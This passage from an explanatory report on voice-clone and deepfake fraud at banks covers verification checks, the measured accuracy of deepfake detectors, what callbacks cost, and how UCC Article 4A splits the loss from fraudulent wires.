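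These judgments are based mostly on how the checks work, since there is little measurement to support them. In the 2025 survey by Federal Reserve Financial Services, institutions named mandatory callbacks and PIN codes among their remedies for wire fraud. Those answers show what risk officers favor, but not how much fraud either remedy prevents.

### A password reset

A help desk can use the same four checks when a caller who sounds like a colleague says he has lost his phone and can't sign in.

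- **Callback:** The agent calls the number in the personnel file. This fails if the phone really is lost, or if someone recently changed the number.
- **Second approver:** The employee's manager confirms the request, after the agent contacts the manager through the directory. It fails if the caller supplies the manager's number or brings a "manager" onto the line.
- **Limit and delay:** The new password opens email but not payment systems until the next day. An intruder can still read the email and use it to prepare another fraud.
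- **Separate system:** The employee approves the reset on a device already registered to him. If he has none left, he can show identification in person.

A call about a lost phone is harder to verify than a wire request, because the caller's excuse rules out the best checks. Remote staff may be unable to come to an office, and an attacker can claim to be remote too, so the bank is only as secure as the help desk's procedure for remote staff. A bank that issues passkeys to everyone can still be exposed if an agent will register a new one for anybody who sounds right.

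### Voice biometrics, liveness checks and detectors

Voice biometric software compares a caller's speech with a stored sample of the customer's voice. A clone imitates what the software measures, so a match adds little evidence beyond how the caller sounds to the agent. One paper covered in Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushing pace on need for advanced deepfake detection tools* forecasts continued "erosion of trust in voice as a primary identity control".

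Voice matching can still be useful for small matters. TechRadar's *AI voice fraud is exploiting contact centers* describes an approach in which a customer with a low-risk question might need only a voice match and a familiar device. A large transfer would trigger a stronger check, such as a biometric prompt in the bank's app or confirmation through another channel.

Liveness checks stop a fraudster who holds a photograph up to the camera. They work less well against software that swaps faces in real time and against injection attacks, which bypass the camera. Benda says banks increasingly combine liveness checks with tools that detect injection attacks. In its companion paper, the Coordinating Council also asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, for updated guidance on liveness technology.

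Automated detectors look for traces that generation software leaves in a file. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of these detectors on real-world material, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or on the detection site TrueMedia.org. They then tested the versions of 22 commercial models available in December 2024, from companies including Pindrop. The table shows the best commercial model for each kind of material.

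| Material | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Flagged items that were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| Audio | 89% | 84% | 89% |
| Images | 82% | 71% | 99% |

No commercial model reached 90% accuracy. Trained analysts who checked one another's labels disagreed on fewer than 10% of items, so Chandra and colleagues think a good detector should get at least 90% right.

The audio result is probably too favorable. When the analysts couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labeled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it. Fakes that the detectors missed were therefore less likely to enter the test as fakes. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this.

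Even if its reported figures hold, the audio detector would produce many false alarms at a bank. The figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of genuine recordings. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, ten of them fake, it would catch eight fakes and flag about 740 genuine requests, so only about 1% of the flagged requests would be fake. The image detector wrongly flagged only about 1% of genuine pictures, which makes it more practical for screening account applications, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

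Free, open-source detectors did much worse. Researchers often measure a detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Three open-source audio models scored 0.99 or more on the collections their developers had used, but 0.43 to 0.58 on the real-world recordings.

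Accuracy rose greatly, to between 82% and 86%, when Chandra and colleagues retrained the same three models on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest. Background music still lowered the retrained models' accuracy by about 18 points, and a fraudster can easily add it. Silence and noise, both common on phone calls, also caused errors.

Later work suggests that commercial products may be only slightly better than open-source detectors, at least for images. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned a simple open-source image detector more carefully and reached 81%, just below the best commercial model's 82%. A bank with someone to maintain the software could therefore get a similar result without buying a product.

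Detectors have also failed in newer tests. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a collection of deceptive images on which leading detectors did little better than chance, and a test in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source models. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites research in which small, deliberate alterations to a file fooled detectors that had otherwise performed well. Both papers are from July 2026, but they still cite Deepfake-Eval-2024 for the accuracy of commercial products on real-world material. Both the products and the fakes have had nearly two years to improve since then.

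None of these tests used live calls to a bank, where a detector has to work quickly on compressed audio. An alert from a detector can still be a good reason to start a callback, but detectors become dangerous if staff skip the callback when there is no alert.

### What the checks cost

Callbacks take little staff time. Suppose a bank sends 10,000 wires a year, 500 of them to new accounts, and spends ten minutes confirming each of those 500. The calls would take about 83 hours a year and cost about $5,000 at $60 an hour. The bank would break even if they prevented one $480,000 loss every 96 years.

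The larger burden falls on people waiting for their money. A house sale may miss its closing time, or a supplier may hold a shipment, because the person who can confirm the payment is in a meeting. A large credit union told Federal Reserve Financial Services that more secure systems are also more inconvenient for account holders. *Bank Frauds and Fallout*, by the law firm Baird Holm, warns that manual review of transactions would "slow commerce to a crawl". That is a good argument against reviewing every payment by hand, but it doesn't rule out checking the few that are both large and unusual.

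Customers may also ignore the call. According to a survey reported in ABA Banking Journal (2026), roughly 85% of consumers no longer answer unknown numbers. Many are right not to, given how often criminals pose as banks. Displaying the bank's name and reason for calling might help, though customers would then have to trust the display. It would be safer to send a notice in the bank's app and let the customer call the number on their card.

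Staff risk offending a superior or an important client when they question a request. *When Anyone Can Be Anyone*, published by ACAMS, an association for financial-crime specialists, argues that institutions should treat confirmation through a second channel as normal and support employees who escalate odd requests. Applying the rule to everyone makes this easier, because a clerk who calls back every executive isn't accusing any of them of being an impostor.

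### Who bears the loss on a business wire

If the checks fail and nobody recovers the money, who bears the loss on a fraudulent business wire usually depends on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model laws that US states have adopted with some variations. The fraudster has usually disappeared, so Article 4A divides the loss among the victims.

The analysis starts with whether the customer authorized the payment. If the customer did, the loss is the customer's. If not, the bank normally has to refund the money. The bank can shift the loss to the customer by proving three things, set out in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), the text of New York's version:

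1. It had agreed with the customer on a security procedure for verifying payment orders.
2. The procedure was "commercially reasonable".
3. The bank accepted the order in good faith and followed the procedure, along with any agreed restrictions on payments.

Who pays can therefore depend on whom the fraudster chooses to deceive. The table applies these rules to the $480,000 wire under four versions of the deception.

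| Whom the fraudster deceives | What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A bank employee, in the voice of the bank's own financial officer | The bank sends its own money | The bank |
| A bank employee, in the voice of a customer's financial officer | The bank sends the customer's money without authorization | The bank, unless it proves the three points |
| A customer's payments clerk, in the voice of the customer's financial officer | The clerk orders the wire from the bank | The customer, if the clerk had authority to order wires |
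| A customer's employee, in the voice of the bank's fraud department | The fraudster uses stolen login details to order the wire | The customer, if the bank proves the three points |

A deceived employee can still authorize a payment. In *Niram v. Sterling National Bank* (2023), employees followed fraudulent instructions from a compromised email account, and the court held that they had actual authority to start the transfers. *Small World, Big Schemes* (Hytken, Peterson and Taylor, 2026) cites the case as an example of customers bearing the loss after a fraudster tricked them into paying. A cloned voice would probably lead to the same result as the email, since an employee's authority doesn't depend on how convincing the lie was.

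When the bank's employee is the one deceived, the procedure matters much more. Article 4A doesn't prescribe one, but its examples include codes, encryption and callbacks, according to materials from the University at Buffalo School of Law. The bank can't show that it followed the procedure if the employee skipped a callback agreed with the customer because the voice sounded right. It has a much better case if the employee made the callback correctly but a fraudster had taken over the customer's phone.

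Judges decide whether a procedure was commercially reasonable. They consider the customer's wishes, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The procedure doesn't have to be the best available. Hytken and colleagues contrast two cases:

- In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), a federal appeals court found basic online banking security unreasonable for that particular customer.
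- In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), another appeals court accepted passwords, daily limits and device checks, particularly because the customer had declined dual approval.

Under Article 4A, a weaker procedure automatically counts as reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a reasonable one and agreed in writing to be bound by payments made under it. A business that refuses a second approver because the extra step is a nuisance may therefore be accepting the loss from a fraudulent payment. Since June 3, 2026, New York's version has required a "record" of the agreement instead of writing.

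Standards also change with what other banks do. Verifying large wires only by recognizing the customer's voice might have been defensible years ago, but it would probably be hard to defend in court now that cloning a voice costs a few dollars.

Even if the bank proves all three points, it bears the loss if the customer proves that nobody it had trusted with payments was involved in the fraud, and that the fraud didn't involve access or information obtained from a source the customer controlled. It is unclear how this rule applies to a cloned voice. If the fraudster copied the financial officer's voice from a video on the customer's website, the bank could argue that the voice came from a source the customer controlled.

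The outcome of Hegira's lawsuit depended on its agreement with the bank. Hegira argued that Fifth Third's risk scoring, alerts and holds should have stopped the 14 wires. A federal court in Michigan dismissed the suit on July 30, 2026, because Hegira hadn't alleged that it and the bank agreed to use those tools as security procedures. The decision is in some tension with the general rule that a bank refunds unauthorized payments unless it proves that it followed an agreed procedure, and another court might put more of the burden on the bank. Even so, a business that expects its bank to hold unusual wires should get that promise into the agreement.

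Customers sometimes sue for negligence instead, but courts reject many of these claims because Article 4A takes precedence over them. Hytken and colleagues describe two federal decisions from 2025 with different outcomes. A New York court rejected a claim that a bank should have warned a customer about likely wire fraud. A Texas court allowed claims about a bank's failure to train its employees, because that failure came before the transfer and wasn't part of processing it.

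The receiving bank offers little protection to a payer who enters the right supplier's name with the wrong account number. Studco, a building-products company, followed a fake supplier's emailed instructions and sent payments to an account at 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union. The name on the payments didn't match the account. A trial court held the credit union liable, but an appeals court reversed in March 2025 because the credit union had no actual knowledge of the mismatch, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Fourth Circuit Holds UCC Article 4A Requires Beneficiary Bank’s Actual Knowledge* explains. The Supreme Court declined to review the case that October, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025).

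A callback can also matter in a dispute between the two businesses. Proskauer's *California Court Holds Defendants Liable for Fraudulent Wire Transfer* (2025) describes a case in which a California appeals court considered whether the payer had called to confirm the wire instructions, especially when they conflicted with earlier arrangements. Banks and their customers should therefore record each callback, including the time, the number dialed, where that number came from and who answered.
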